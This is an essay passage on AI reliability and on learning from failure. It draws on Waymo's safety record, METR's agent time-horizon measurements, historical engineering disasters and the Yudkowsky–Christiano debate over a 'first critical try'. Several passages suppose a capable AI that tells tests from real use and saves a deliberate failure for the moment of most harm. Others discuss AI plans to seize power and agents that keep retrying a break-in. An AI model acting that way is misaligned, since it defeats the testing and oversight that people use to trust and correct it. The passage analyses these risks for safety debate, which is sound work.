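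These figures are compatible with the recalls. A car that drives past a stopped school bus usually hits nobody, so most such violations don't appear in crash statistics. Waymo has come close to reliable control over one kind of failure, injury crashes, on surface streets in certain cities, but it has not yet shown the same for construction zones on freeways.

### Brooks and Karpathy on the gap

Rodney Brooks, the roboticist Russell was answering about superintelligent programs, has long warned that successful demonstrations make people expect products too soon. In a list of dated predictions published on 1 January 2018, he said he did not expect to see, before 2032, a driverless taxi service that could pick people up and drop them off wherever they liked, even within part of a major American city. He thought a more limited service would not reach 50 of the country's 100 biggest cities before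 2028.

The 2032 prediction was too pessimistic. Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone in 2024, and the service comes very close to what Brooks described, although the cars sometimes stop a short walk away and remote staff advise them when they are stuck. The 2028 prediction looks much better, since Waymo was in only 15 cities with little more than a year to go. Brooks was also closer to the truth than many car makers. Ford promised in 2016 to have driverless cars carrying paying passengers by 2021, but in 2022 it gave up and closed its driverless-car venture, Argo AI.

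Andrej Karpathy, who led the work on Tesla's self-driving software from 2017 to 2022, gives a more precise account of why the gap is so long. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that a ride he took in one of Google's cars about a decade earlier had been perfect. In his view, a demonstration that works 90% of the time has achieved only the first "nine" of reliability, and each further nine, to 99% and then to 99.9%, takes as much work again. He estimated that Tesla had added two or three nines in his five years there. He expected the same slow progress wherever mistakes have serious consequences, including in software that handles people's private data.

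The record of driverless cars supports Karpathy fairly well so far. Waymo's cars drove impressively in 2014 and were still driving into construction zones in 2026. It is less clear whether AI agents will improve as slowly, because Karpathy's rule is about the work each additional nine of reliability requires, and an industry that does more work each year can add nines faster.

### Why a successful demonstration proves so little

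Demonstrations are persuasive partly because people judge a self-driving car as they would a human driver, and a person who drives well for an hour can probably drive. But competent human drivers in the United States cover tens of millions of miles for every death, so an hour's drive is far too short to distinguish a car that is this safe from one that is a thousand times as deadly.

A short calculation gives the number of trials that would be enough. Suppose every mile carries the same small chance of a fatal failure, *p*, independently of the other miles. The chance of getting through one mile safely is 1 − *p*, so the chance of getting through *n* miles safely is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is small, this is almost exactly e^(−*pn*).

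Someone who wants to be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below *p* needs a failure-free run so long that a car with that failure rate would have had only a 5% chance of completing it. For any level of confidence *C*, the condition is e^(−*pn*) = 1 − *C*. Taking logarithms gives:

*n* = −ln(1 − *C*) / *p*

For 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is very nearly 3, so the number of trials needed is about three divided by the failure rate.

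In 2016 Kalra and Paddock applied this to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report. The death rate on American roads was 1.09 per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a news account of the report, explains that dividing 3 by this rate gives 275 million miles, the distance the cars would have to drive without a death just to show that they were no worse than people. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12 and a half years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence before cars went on sale, and that some more demanding comparisons would take hundreds of billions of miles.

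The formula also works in reverse. For drives of different lengths, the table gives the highest failure rate consistent with the result at 95% confidence, assuming nothing went wrong (which was not true in 1995).

| Distance without a failure | Comparable to | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 60 miles | The 2007 DARPA race | One every 20 miles |
| 2,850 miles | The 1995 drive | One every 950 miles |
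| 1 million miles | Waymo by January 2023 | One every 330,000 miles |
| 275 million miles | RAND's requirement | One every 92 million miles |

Waymo's 271.3 million miles come very close to RAND's number, but that number applies only if nobody died. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stationary traffic that included an empty Waymo, and a man was killed. The Waymo was not at fault, but the American death rate counts deaths regardless of who caused the crash, so a fair count can't simply leave this one out. With one death in the record, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. Waymo says that fatal crashes are still too rare for a direct comparison.

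Less serious crashes provide evidence much sooner. Human drivers have 3.91 injury crashes per million miles, so fewer than 800,000 miles without one would show that a car was no worse. For serious injuries, at 0.23 per million miles, the figure is 13 million. This is why Waymo can already make strong claims about injuries. A car that causes fewer injuries will probably also cause fewer deaths, because minor and fatal crashes often have the same causes. For other technologies, small failures may reveal much less about large ones, since an AI office assistant that never misspells a name, for example, could still delete the company's accounts.

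### What changes when the software or the road changes

The calculation assumes that the system and the way people use it stay the same. Lorenzo Strigini, a specialist in software reliability, points this out in a message that Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. He agrees that RAND's conclusion holds when the only evidence is distance driven without an accident.

Driverless cars do not meet this assumption for long, because their developers keep changing the software. Each new version starts with no miles of its own, but the old version's miles still count for something, since most of the code is the same and engineers can replay old situations in a simulator to see what the new version would do. How much they count depends on whether the engineers are right that the change did not affect anything else. Even a change meant to improve safety needs its own evidence, as Waymo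 found with school buses.

A self-driving car may also be used on new kinds of road. A system's *operating domain* is the range of conditions for which testing or use has established its performance. For Waymo this has mostly meant the surface streets of warm cities. Its comparisons leave out freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow. The ban shows why 200 million miles of city driving could not establish whether the cars would manage freeways, even though human drivers generally find freeways safer. Waymo's researchers calculated that people have fatal crashes 2.3 times as often per mile on surface streets. But a closed lane on a freeway may look different from a closed street, and a car approaches it much faster.

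Another assumption is that one failure does not make the next more likely. That is roughly true of human drivers, but not of a fleet whose cars share their software. When three Waymo cars entered the same construction zone, they were probably repeating one mistake. A fault that is very rare on an ordinary day could appear in hundreds of cars at once if something unusual, such as a flood or a power cut, affected the whole city.

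All these difficulties apply to AI agents, and some are worse. Developers replace a model within months, and customers give it tasks that nobody tried in testing. The owner of a driverless car can keep it within a set area, but a general-purpose agent has no obvious equivalent, because its users decide what situations it will face.

### Time horizons for AI agents

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures the length of the tasks they can complete, defined as the time a skilled person would need. An agent's 50% *time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a 16-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a job that would take a skilled person two working days. The horizon measures what agents can do at all, so on its own it is closer to the 1995 drive than to Waymo's injury figures.

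In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) offers a simple way to estimate what an agent can do dependably. He assumes that the agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, with time again measured by how long a person would take. The agent's chance of reaching time *t* without failing is then e^(−λ*t*), where λ is the failure rate. The same formula describes radioactive decay, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. An agent with an even chance of completing a one-day task therefore has a one in four chance of completing a two-day task.

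If the agent succeeds with probability *q* on tasks of length *T*, then *T* = −ln(*q*)/λ. The failure rate cancels when one horizon is divided by another:

80% horizon / 50% horizon = ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) = 0.32

99% horizon / 50% horizon = ln(0.99) / ln(0.5) = 0.0145

Under this model, an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours can do tasks of about 5 hours with 80% reliability, but only tasks of about 14 minutes with 99% reliability.

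In 2026, METR evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and estimated a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The ratio is therefore at most 0.19, well below the 0.32 that Ord's model predicts. But METR warns that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the size of the gap is uncertain and would be wider if the true 50% horizon is longer. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the ratios for earlier models were also below Ord's prediction, at between a sixth and a quarter.

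### Do agents fail less as a task goes on?

In February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord withdrew the assumption of a constant failure rate, accepting the result of Gus Hamilton's reanalysis of METR's data. Hamilton had used a more flexible formula, in which the chance of reaching time *t* without failing is e^(−(*t*/*s*)^*k*), where *s* sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if *k* is 1 and falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1. Hamilton found values of *k* below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6.

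If agents' failure rate falls during a task but their 50% horizon stays the same, they must fail more near the start, which makes them less dependable even on short tasks. The table compares the two assumptions for an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours.

| Success rate wanted | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate (*k* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5 hours 9 minutes | 2 hours 25 minutes |
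| 90% | 2 hours 26 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 50 seconds |

The measured 80% horizon for Mythos Preview lies between the two columns. No comparable measurement exists for the bottom row. METR's own formula fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long, so Ord calls such horizons "deeply uncertain". The data are lacking because, under the failure-free formula, a tester needs about 300 different tasks of a given length, with no failures, to show with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds on 99% of tasks of that length. METR's original suite had 170 tasks of all lengths.

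A mix of easy and hard tasks may also explain Hamilton's curve. Suppose that half of all tasks are hard, with a constant 50% chance of failure in each hour, and the other half are easy, with a constant 1% chance. The agent fails in the first hour on 25.5% of attempts. Of the attempts that remain, only 17.4% fail in the second hour, because most are at easy tasks. The overall failure rate falls even though the agent never becomes more dependable during any task.

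Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's success curves cannot rule it out, however precise they are, and proposes running each task several times instead. If the tasks differ greatly in difficulty, an agent will tend to succeed every time at some and fail every time at others. Zhao cites an earlier finding that an agent's repeated runs at the same task all had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Zhao's reanalysis found evidence against a falling failure rate for five leading models in METR's older data, but the results for the newer data depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The paper is a preprint, and its assumptions are hard to check.

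For someone deciding whether to trust an agent, the 83% is probably the most useful number. An agent with a 50% success rate apparently tends to do about half its tasks consistently well and fail at the rest, rather than having an even chance at each. If users knew which tasks it could do, they could give it only those and get much better reliability, much as Waymo did by starting in the suburbs of Phoenix. But to identify those tasks, they would need a better guide to difficulty than the time a person takes.

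### Does unreliability delay the danger?

Ord also calculated that if horizons doubled every seven months, agents would do a task of any given length with 99% reliability about four years after they could do it half the time. With *k* at 0.6, the wait is about six years. Recent estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months, which would shorten these waits to about two years and three and a half years. On the constant-rate model, each additional nine of reliability takes the same amount of time, much as Karpathy would expect.

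AI agents may be gaining nines of reliability faster than self-driving cars did. When Ord wrote his paper, the best model's 80% horizon was 15 minutes. About a year later, Mythos Preview's is 12 times as long. If the constant-rate model is roughly right, the failure rate per hour fell more than tenfold, or one nine, in that time, whereas Karpathy credits Tesla with two or three nines in five years. The comparison is rough because METR changed its set of tasks in between and an 80% success rate is a very low standard for a car.

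People draw opposite conclusions about risk from the gap between capability and dependability. Some conclude that the gap gives society time, which would make the long wait for driverless taxis reassuring. A plan to seize power would presumably have many steps, and an agent with a 90% chance of completing each of ten steps has only a 35% chance of completing them all. Companies will also hesitate to give important work to agents that often fail, which is one reason the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly.

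The opposite conclusion is that people will use AI systems before they are dependable. Uber, for example, tested a car on public roads in Tempe with its emergency braking switched off. Agents are easier to put to work early than cars, because a faulty program usually injures nobody and the user can ask for another. A company may make large profits with an agent that succeeds 80% of the time. Its staff may then stop checking the agent's work carefully and miss a rare serious error.

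Some harmful acts do not require dependability either. If an agent has a 1% chance of breaking into a computer system on each independent attempt, 300 attempts give it a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. This is the failure-free formula with success in place of failure. Retrying helps much less if the agent fails at the same targets every time, as it might, given the 83% figure, or if the defenders notice the first attempt and respond.

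The two conclusions are about different dangers, so both can be right. Unreliability probably delays harms that require a long series of successes, especially if one visible failure would expose the system. It doesn't delay harms caused by the errors themselves, or by an agent that can easily keep trying. Waymo's record gives limited support to the hopeful view, because the company expanded in stages and California could take its cars off the freeway within a week of the incidents. Anyone who cites that record to predict a slow and careful spread of AI agents has to show that the agents' developers will face similar limits.

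Even a very low failure rate in testing would not rule out deliberate failures. Suppose a shop manager watches a new cashier make 300 sales and sees no theft. By the formula, she can be 95% confident that he steals in fewer than 1% of the sales she watches. But she has learned very little about what he does when she is out, because a thief would wait until then. A capable AI system that could tell tests from real use, and had something to gain by misbehaving, might likewise pass any number of trials, and it could save its one failure for when that failure would do the most harm.

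## Whether control can be learned by trial and error

After Waymo's cars drove into a construction zone, the company could start correcting them because they had hurt nobody, it soon knew about the mistake, and it could still send them new software. Engineers have made many dangerous machines safe by finding out why one failed and changing the next. LeCun expects AI to become safe by the same process. Yudkowsky and Soares think it will not work for superintelligence, because the most important failure would leave nobody alive to learn from it.

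### Steamboats and airliners

In the 1820s, the boilers of American river steamboats often exploded. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) compares the explosions on the country's western rivers with the distance that passengers and crew travelled. The table averages the paper's yearly rates over five-year periods and leaves out other dangers, such as fires.

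| Period | Explosions per 100 million person-miles | Deaths per 100 million person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1826–30 | 4.9 | 35 |
| 1831–35 | 1.7 | 15 |
| 1836–40 | 1.8 | 21 |
| 1841–45 | 1.1 | 8 |
| 1846–50 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 1851–55 | 0.5 | 6 |
| 1856–60 | 0.2 | 3 |

The death rate fell by more than 90% in thirty years, though unevenly, because single disasters had a large effect on it. For example, the explosion of the *Moselle* near Cincinnati killed 151 people in April 1838.

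Much of the improvement came from small changes by mechanics. Most explosions happened at or near a dock. Crews kept the fires burning during stops to save time, but the pumps that fed water to the boilers ran off the main shaft and stopped when the boat did. The water level then fell, and the fire weakened the exposed metal. By about 1850 many boats had a separate pump, called the "doctor", that worked at the dock.

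Scientific explanations took longer to reach the rivers. Some people believed that the water in a boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, and that the hydrogen then exploded. Between 1831 and 1836, researchers at the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia disproved this with experiments, and also blew up test boilers in a quarry. But the institute printed only 500 separate copies of its report, and few people on the rivers knew of it until the government published long extracts in 1849.

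Congress passed a weak inspection law in 1838, which had no measurable effect. A stronger law in 1852 required inspectors to test each boiler every year with water at one and a half times its working pressure. In 1853 the explosion rate was less than a quarter of what the earlier trend predicted. Langlois and colleagues think the second law probably helped, although their paper is a first draft and they can't rule out other causes. Explosions had been getting rarer for decades before the 1852 law.

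Airliners have an even better record. According to Flight Safety Foundation's *Steady Improvement*, Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated a passenger's risk of dying per boarding on scheduled flights worldwide. The risk fell from one in 350,000 in 1968–77 to one in 750,000 in the next decade, and then to one in 1.3 million, one in 2.7 million and one in 7.9 million in the three decades after that. In 2018–22 it was one in 13.7 million, about 39 times lower than in 1968–77.

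Engineers learned from accidents with the first jet airliner, the British de Havilland Comet, which began carrying passengers in 1952. In January 1954 a Comet broke up over the Mediterranean. Its operator grounded the fleet, and engineers who suspected a fire made dozens of changes before flights resumed in March. Sixteen days later another Comet broke up. Investigators then put a whole fuselage in a tank and used water to raise and lower the cabin pressure, as repeated flights would, until the fuselage tore open. They found that metal fatigue had caused the crashes. De Havilland had tested a piece of cabin for fatigue, but had first pumped it up to twice the normal pressure, which happened to make the metal last longer.

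In *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety*, LeCun likens worrying about the alignment of superhuman AI today to worrying about the safety of turbojets in 1920. No turbojet aircraft flew until 1939, so anyone who tried to make one safe in 1920 would have been guessing at the design. The comparison is a good argument that people can't work out much detail in advance, but it assumes that the first failures will be small enough to learn from. That was true of the Comet jet airliner. Its two accidents in 1954 killed 56 people, and de Havilland went on to build better Comets.

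Stuart Russell also cites ordinary engineering, but he draws a different lesson. He has remarked that civil engineers don't talk about building bridges that stay up, because staying up is part of what they mean by building a bridge, and he thinks AI researchers should treat safety the same way. LeCun predicts that engineers will make AI safe in the ordinary course of their work, while Russell says that work ought to include safety. The two would agree about a mature industry, but steamboat builders sold boats for decades before they treated safe boilers as essential.

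### Four conditions for learning from failure

Suppose a boiler has just exploded. The next one will be safer as a result only if four conditions hold:

1. The failure is survivable.
2. Someone notices it in time.
3. Its lesson carries over to the next version.
4. The means of correction survive it.

The first condition is that whoever has to learn from a failure survives it. In aviation, the learner was the field as a whole rather than any one pilot. Otto Lilienthal died from a glider crash, but the Wright brothers read about it and went on to fly.

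A boiler explosion is easy to notice, but asbestos causes disease decades after people breathe it in. By the time doctors understood the danger, builders had put asbestos into millions of buildings. How early people need to notice a failure depends on how fast the harm spreads compared with how fast they can respond.

The third condition fails if people draw the wrong lesson, as the engineers did after the first Comet accident of 1954. It can also fail because the next machine is different, or because the lesson never reaches the people who run it. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, first published in 1881, reports that 170 boilers exploded in the United States in 1880 and killed 259 people. The largest group of these explosions was in sawmills and other woodworking mills, even though riverboats had become much safer long before.

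Finally, a failure may destroy whatever people would have used to fix it. Someone who forgets the password to her email account can usually ask for a new one, but that doesn't help if the company sends it to the same account.

If one of these conditions does not hold, people cannot count on learning from a machine's failure, but they can still make the next machine safer by other means, such as theory or tests that do not put anyone at risk.

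The conditions make learning possible but do not ensure that it happens. British factory boilers met all four for most of the nineteenth century. Bartrip reports in *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* that explosions killed 209 people in the 1840s, 486 in the 1850s and 710 in the 1860s. Better records and the spread of steam power explain part of the increase, but deaths rose faster than the horsepower of the country's stationary engines.

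Some owners put bricks on their boilers' safety valves to raise the pressure. When a boiler killed someone, the inquest jury rarely understood the cause and usually ruled the death accidental. The engineer William Fairbairn complained that owners often took these verdicts as permission to go on neglecting their boilers. He helped found an inspection association in Manchester in 1855, but by 1870 independent inspectors were examining fewer than a fifth of the country's boilers.

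Deaths fell after about 1870, while the use of boilers grew. Bartrip suggests several reasons, including stronger steel, private inspection and better medical care, but cannot say which mattered most. The improvement itself is open to some doubt. According to Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament, a minister said in 1895 that about one boiler in 2,000 exploded each year, the same as in 1871, though he admitted that he did not know how many boilers there were. If the steam engine is an example of learning from mistakes, the learning was slow, because Britain had about seventy years of explosions before the number of deaths began to fall.

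### Two lost spacecraft

In 2026 Yudkowsky published an essay about projects in which a failure cannot be undone. One of his examples is Viking 1, which landed on Mars in 1976. Nobody could go to Mars to repair it, so its engineers designed it to receive new software by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to help it manage its ageing battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive a correction. NASA tried to guess where the antenna was pointing, but never made contact again.

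This was an *irretrievable failure*, meaning one that allows no second attempt or repair. Viking 1 met the first three conditions but not the fourth. The loss harmed nobody, the engineers noticed it at once, and they could apply the lesson to later spacecraft. Yudkowsky argues that a clever method of repair makes a spacecraft easier to save, but engineers still cannot physically reach it. If something damages the repair method itself, they are no better off than they would have been without it.

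The example has limits. One reader of the essay objected that the mistake was in software written on Earth, so more careful checking could have caught it. The lander had also far outlasted its planned 90-day mission. Remote repairs often work, too. In 2024, NASA engineers restored the data from Voyager 1, a probe launched in 1977 and by then about 15 billion miles away, by moving some of its software to a different part of its memory.

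Still, learning from a mistake does not always prevent a similar one. NASA had learned from Viking 1 that a faulty update could cut off contact with a spacecraft. But 24 years later, in 2006, engineers sent another Mars spacecraft, Mars Global Surveyor, an update that went to the wrong places in its memory. Several months later, the error caused one of its batteries to overheat, left its antenna pointing the wrong way, and ended the mission.

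The second spacecraft Yudkowsky discusses is Mars Observer, which NASA launched in September 1992 at a cost of $813 million. The agency lost contact 11 months later, three days before the spacecraft was due to enter orbit around Mars. Most likely, small amounts of propellant leaked past valves during the long flight and collected in the pipes, so that when the spacecraft prepared to fire its engine, fuel and oxidiser mixed there and burst a pipe.

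The second condition failed here as well as the fourth. Nobody had noticed the leak, and the spacecraft's transmitter had been switched off, as planned, to protect it while the fuel tanks were being pressurized. Investigators had no data from the moment of failure, so they had to work out the cause by elimination.

Mars Observer is also an example of lessons that did not carry over well. Its designers borrowed much of their equipment from Earth-orbiting satellites. Those satellites usually pressurised their tanks within days of launch, so their valves did not need to hold back vapour for 11 months. Tests on the ground had not reproduced the slow leak either. Yudkowsky points out that NASA had experience of earlier probes, exact knowledge of the relevant physics and years to prepare. All of this brought Mars Observer very close to its destination, but was not enough for the mission to succeed.

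NASA could not recover the spacecraft, but it could try again. Engineers put spare versions of most of the lost instruments on Mars Global Surveyor, which reached Mars in 1997 and worked for nine years. Whether a project allows a second attempt therefore depends on what counts as the project. Yudkowsky has in mind an AI failure that would leave no one alive to make another attempt.

### Why people can control a reactor

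Some processes are too fast for a person to correct. In a nuclear reactor, neutrons split uranium atoms, which release more neutrons, which split more atoms. If each generation of neutrons is exactly as large as the one before, the power stays constant. If each generation is 0.1% larger, the power grows. How fast it grows depends on the average time between one generation and the next. The time in which power grows by a factor of *e*, or about 2.7, is:

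growth time = average generation time / surplus

Most neutrons appear almost instantly when an atom splits, and in a typical reactor they cause the next split within about 0.0001 seconds. If all neutrons were this fast and each generation were 0.1% larger than the last, power would grow by a factor of *e* every 0.0001 / 0.001 = 0.1 seconds. In one second it would grow by a factor of *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000. Neither an operator nor the motors that move the control rods, which absorb neutrons to slow the reaction, could respond in time.

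But about 0.65% of the neutrons from uranium-235 are delayed. They come from the fragments of split atoms, on average about 12.5 seconds later. They are few, but they greatly increase the average:

0.9935 × 0.0001 + 0.0065 × 12.5 ≈ 0.081 seconds

With the same surplus, the growth time is now about 81 seconds, and power rises by only about 1% in a second. That figure uses a simple average. A fuller calculation, which treats the different kinds of fragment separately, gives a growth time of just under a minute, which is still plenty of time to move the control rods.

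The delayed neutrons slow the growth only while the surplus is smaller than their share, 0.65%. Above that, the other neutrons can sustain the growth alone, and the growth time drops back to a fraction of a second. A change of less than 1% in the number of neutrons can therefore take a reactor from slow to explosive growth.

Yudkowsky and Soares find the reactor a useful comparison because they fear that AI could also become dangerous through a small change and then move too fast for people to respond. But the comparison doesn't show that AI has such a threshold. Physicists can calculate the 0.65% figure and have measured it many times, while nobody has found an equivalent number for an AI model. The reactor example is also somewhat encouraging, since engineers who understood the process could keep the surplus well below the limit.

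### Chernobyl

In the early hours of 26 April 1986, operators of a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, were preparing a safety test to find out whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps until the emergency generators started. A 1992 report by the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes what went wrong.

The operators had planned to run the reactor at 700 megawatts of heat or more, but the power dropped to about 30 and they could only raise it to 200. A by-product that absorbs neutrons was building up in the core, so they withdrew almost all the control rods to keep the reactor going. The rules required a reserve equal to at least 15 rods in the core, but the reactor was down to about eight. The control room had no convenient display of the reserve.

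Two features of the design made this very dangerous. The cooling water absorbed neutrons, while blocks of graphite kept the reaction going. If some of the water boiled into steam, it absorbed fewer neutrons, so the power rose and boiled more water. The control rods also had graphite sections at their lower ends. When a fully withdrawn rod began to move into the core, the graphite first pushed water out of the bottom of its channel, so the reaction there briefly increased.

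At 1:23:40 an operator at Chernobyl pressed the emergency shutdown button, and nearly all the rods started down. They needed about 18 seconds to go all the way in, but the reactor exploded within seconds. The 1992 report concluded that the shutdown system may have caused the final surge in power. Unlike Viking 1's engineers, who had lost their means of correction, Chernobyl's operators still had one, but it probably contributed to the failure.

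The designers already knew about the problem with the rods. Engineers had observed it in 1983 at a reactor of the same type in Lithuania, and the designers told other power stations that they would make changes, but did not make them in time. The failure in Lithuania was survivable, and its lesson applied directly to Chernobyl. As with British boilers, people failed to learn even though all four conditions had held.

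The advisory group's first report on the disaster, in 1986, mostly blamed the operators. Its 1992 report gave much more weight to the reactor's design and to poor attitudes to safety throughout the Soviet nuclear industry. If engineers had accepted the first account, they might have trained operators better and left the control rods as they were.

After the Chernobyl accident, engineers changed the control rods in other reactors of the same type, added material that absorbs neutrons and used richer fuel, which made the reactors less sensitive to steam. These reactors kept running, including one at Chernobyl until 2000, and none has exploded since. The accident forced well over 100,000 people from their homes, but the rest of the world could still learn from it.

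### The claim that superintelligence allows one attempt

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence combines the difficulties of several such fields. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) summarises their argument. Like a space probe, a superintelligence may reveal its defects only after it is out of reach. Like a reactor, it could run out of control faster than people can respond, and the margin for error may be narrow. Yudkowsky and Soares also compare the problem to computer security, because any constraints on a superintelligence must withstand an intelligent opponent, which might be the superintelligence itself.

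The table compares the earlier cases with a superintelligence as Yudkowsky and Soares describe it.

| Case | Survivable? | Noticed in time? | Did the lesson carry over? | Did the means of correction survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River steamboats | Yes | Yes | Yes, slowly | Yes |
| Viking 1 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Not for the lander |
| Mars Observer | Yes | No | Yes, to the next mission | Not for the spacecraft |
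| Chernobyl | Yes, for the industry | Yes, in 1983, but nobody acted | Yes, after 1986 | Not for the reactor |
| Superintelligence (their view) | No | Probably not | Not well enough | No |

The older cases are evidence about the last three columns, because they show that careful people have missed slow faults, tested under the wrong conditions and damaged their own means of repair. None of them is evidence about the first column, because people survived every one. The book's website acknowledges this difference and notes that people elsewhere can learn from an explosion at a nuclear power station.

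Whether a misaligned superintelligence could kill everyone is a separate question, which comparisons with spacecraft and reactors cannot settle. Kraus doubts that intelligence alone would be enough, since companies and governments could tighten security, monitor AI systems and use other AI systems to resist a dangerous one. Yudkowsky replies to such suggestions that a plan to avoid disaster does not provide a second attempt if it fails. He is right, but a good enough plan would make a second attempt unnecessary.

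### Learning something and learning enough

In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that people have to align a dangerously capable AI on the "first critical try", meaning the first attempt at which a serious mistake would kill everyone and so prevent any further attempt. The phrase started a long dispute.

Paul Christiano, who developed some of the methods now used to train language models, replied the same year. He accused Yudkowsky of often confusing the claim that people must get alignment right on the first critical try with the claim that they can learn nothing about alignment from experiments and failures before then. Christiano expected experiments to teach researchers a lot, as they do in other kinds of research and development.

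Sam Marks, who has worked on AI safety at Anthropic, argued, like Garfinkel, that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give researchers early failures to learn from. In 2024, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepted that there may be a first critical try, but similarly argued that people still get to learn from every failure that does not end in catastrophe. For example, they might catch an AI that is attempting to take over.

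In his 2026 essay, Yudkowsky answers that he never denied that people learn from earlier attempts. He says NASA learned a great deal from earlier probes, and that Mars Observer would have failed much sooner without those lessons. His question is whether people will have learned enough by the time they build the first system that could kill them. One of his defenders compared the critics to someone who, when a painter friend asks whether the two of them will sell enough pictures to pay the rent, replies that selling pictures brings in money.

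This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks that the possibility of experiments settles the matter. It is less fair to Christiano, who said that researchers could learn a lot. Yudkowsky and his critics disagree about how much of what researchers learn from weaker systems will apply to the first system that could do irreversible harm.

An invented example shows why the amount matters so much. Suppose that a developer's method would give a superintelligence a certain number of separate faults, any one of which would be fatal. Work on weaker systems gives the developer some chance of finding and fixing each fault beforehand. If the chances are independent, the chance of removing them all is the chance for one fault multiplied by itself once for each fault:

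| Chance of fixing each fault | 1 fault | 5 faults | 20 faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 3% | Almost none |
| 90% | 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 99% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

A developer who expects to fix 90% of the faults can truthfully say that she learns a lot from experiments. But if every unfixed fault is fatal and finding one doesn't help her find the rest, her chance of success falls from 90% with one fault to about 12% with twenty. Nobody knows the real numbers, and these assumptions are pessimistic. If one discovery revealed all the faults, she would have a 90% chance even with twenty.

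A single attempt can succeed even if many things could go wrong. NASA's James Webb Space Telescope, launched in December 2021, worked despite having 344 points at which one failure could have ruined the mission, and despite going too far away for a crew to repair it. If each point had been 99.9% reliable, and independent of the others, the telescope would have had only a 71% chance of success, so its engineers probably made each point considerably more reliable than that. The telescope is a good counterexample to the view that careful people always fail on a first attempt, and Yudkowsky does not discuss it. But its engineers could list all 344 points and rehearse the telescope's unfolding on the ground, and AI developers have no such list.

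### How different would the dangerous system be?

Yudkowsky and Soares expect lessons from weaker AIs to carry over badly to stronger ones, because any AI that people can test without risking everyone's lives is, by definition, too weak to kill everyone. The first AI that is strong enough will therefore be in a situation that no earlier AI has been in. Yudkowsky compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether he can be trusted with a billion.

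Much like Collier, Kraus objects that they do not explain why they expect such a clean break. If ability rises gradually, developers can improve their methods at each step. He adds that AI has so far developed from fairly harmless chat assistants, while nuclear weapons developed from explosives that were already deadly.

Both arguments are partly right. A small increase in ability might change a model's behaviour only slightly, in which case most lessons would carry over. But it might also make a harmful plan worth trying for the first time. Water at 99 degrees is nearly as hot as water at 101, but a cook who had only ever seen the first would learn little about steam. Gradual progress therefore helps only if the behaviour that matters also changes gradually. That isn't guaranteed, though the comparison with water doesn't prove that a model's behaviour will change abruptly.

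Developers could partly measure how much tests on earlier models reveal about later ones. For each model they release, they could list the serious faults that people later find and work out what share had already appeared in tests on earlier models. If that share stayed high over several generations, it would favour Christiano's view, while a fall as models became more capable would favour Yudkowsky's. Even if the earlier tests had revealed every fault, developers would still not have tested the final step, to a model whose failure could not be corrected.

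Another hope is that AI systems will do much of the research, so that people learn faster than they could alone. Kraus thinks this may be the best reason for optimism, since nobody can rule out systems that are clever enough to have useful ideas and aligned enough not to kill anyone. On their website, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people have no good way to judge proposed solutions, so an AI would have to be very capable and already well aligned before it could help much. The value of such help again depends on whether people can notice mistakes. An AI that produced a hundred ideas a day would be useful if researchers could tell which ones worked, as the Wrights could with their wind tunnel.

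### Wars also allow one attempt

Yudkowsky's third example is the German invasion of France. From 1929 France built the Maginot Line, a chain of forts along its eastern border, partly to avoid repeating the slaughter of the First World War. France left the Ardennes forest lightly defended because its generals thought an army would need many days to get through. In May 1940 the German army got through much faster than that, and France fell within weeks. The French had learned from an earlier war, and the invasion did not happen all at once, but they had no time to build a new line.

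Critics replied that Germany had only one attempt too, and it won. In most wars, defeat would be very hard for either side to reverse, but one side usually wins. Having a single attempt therefore makes failure final without making it likely, since the odds of failure depend on how hard the task is.

This objection is correct, so calling an attempt "critical" doesn't show that it will probably fail. A surgeon has only one attempt at removing a particular patient's appendix, and she nearly always succeeds. To show that disaster is probable, Yudkowsky also needs his other arguments about how poorly developers understand AI. Another reader noted that the 2026 essay mostly shows that aligning superintelligence could be extremely hard, which is a much weaker claim than saying it is.

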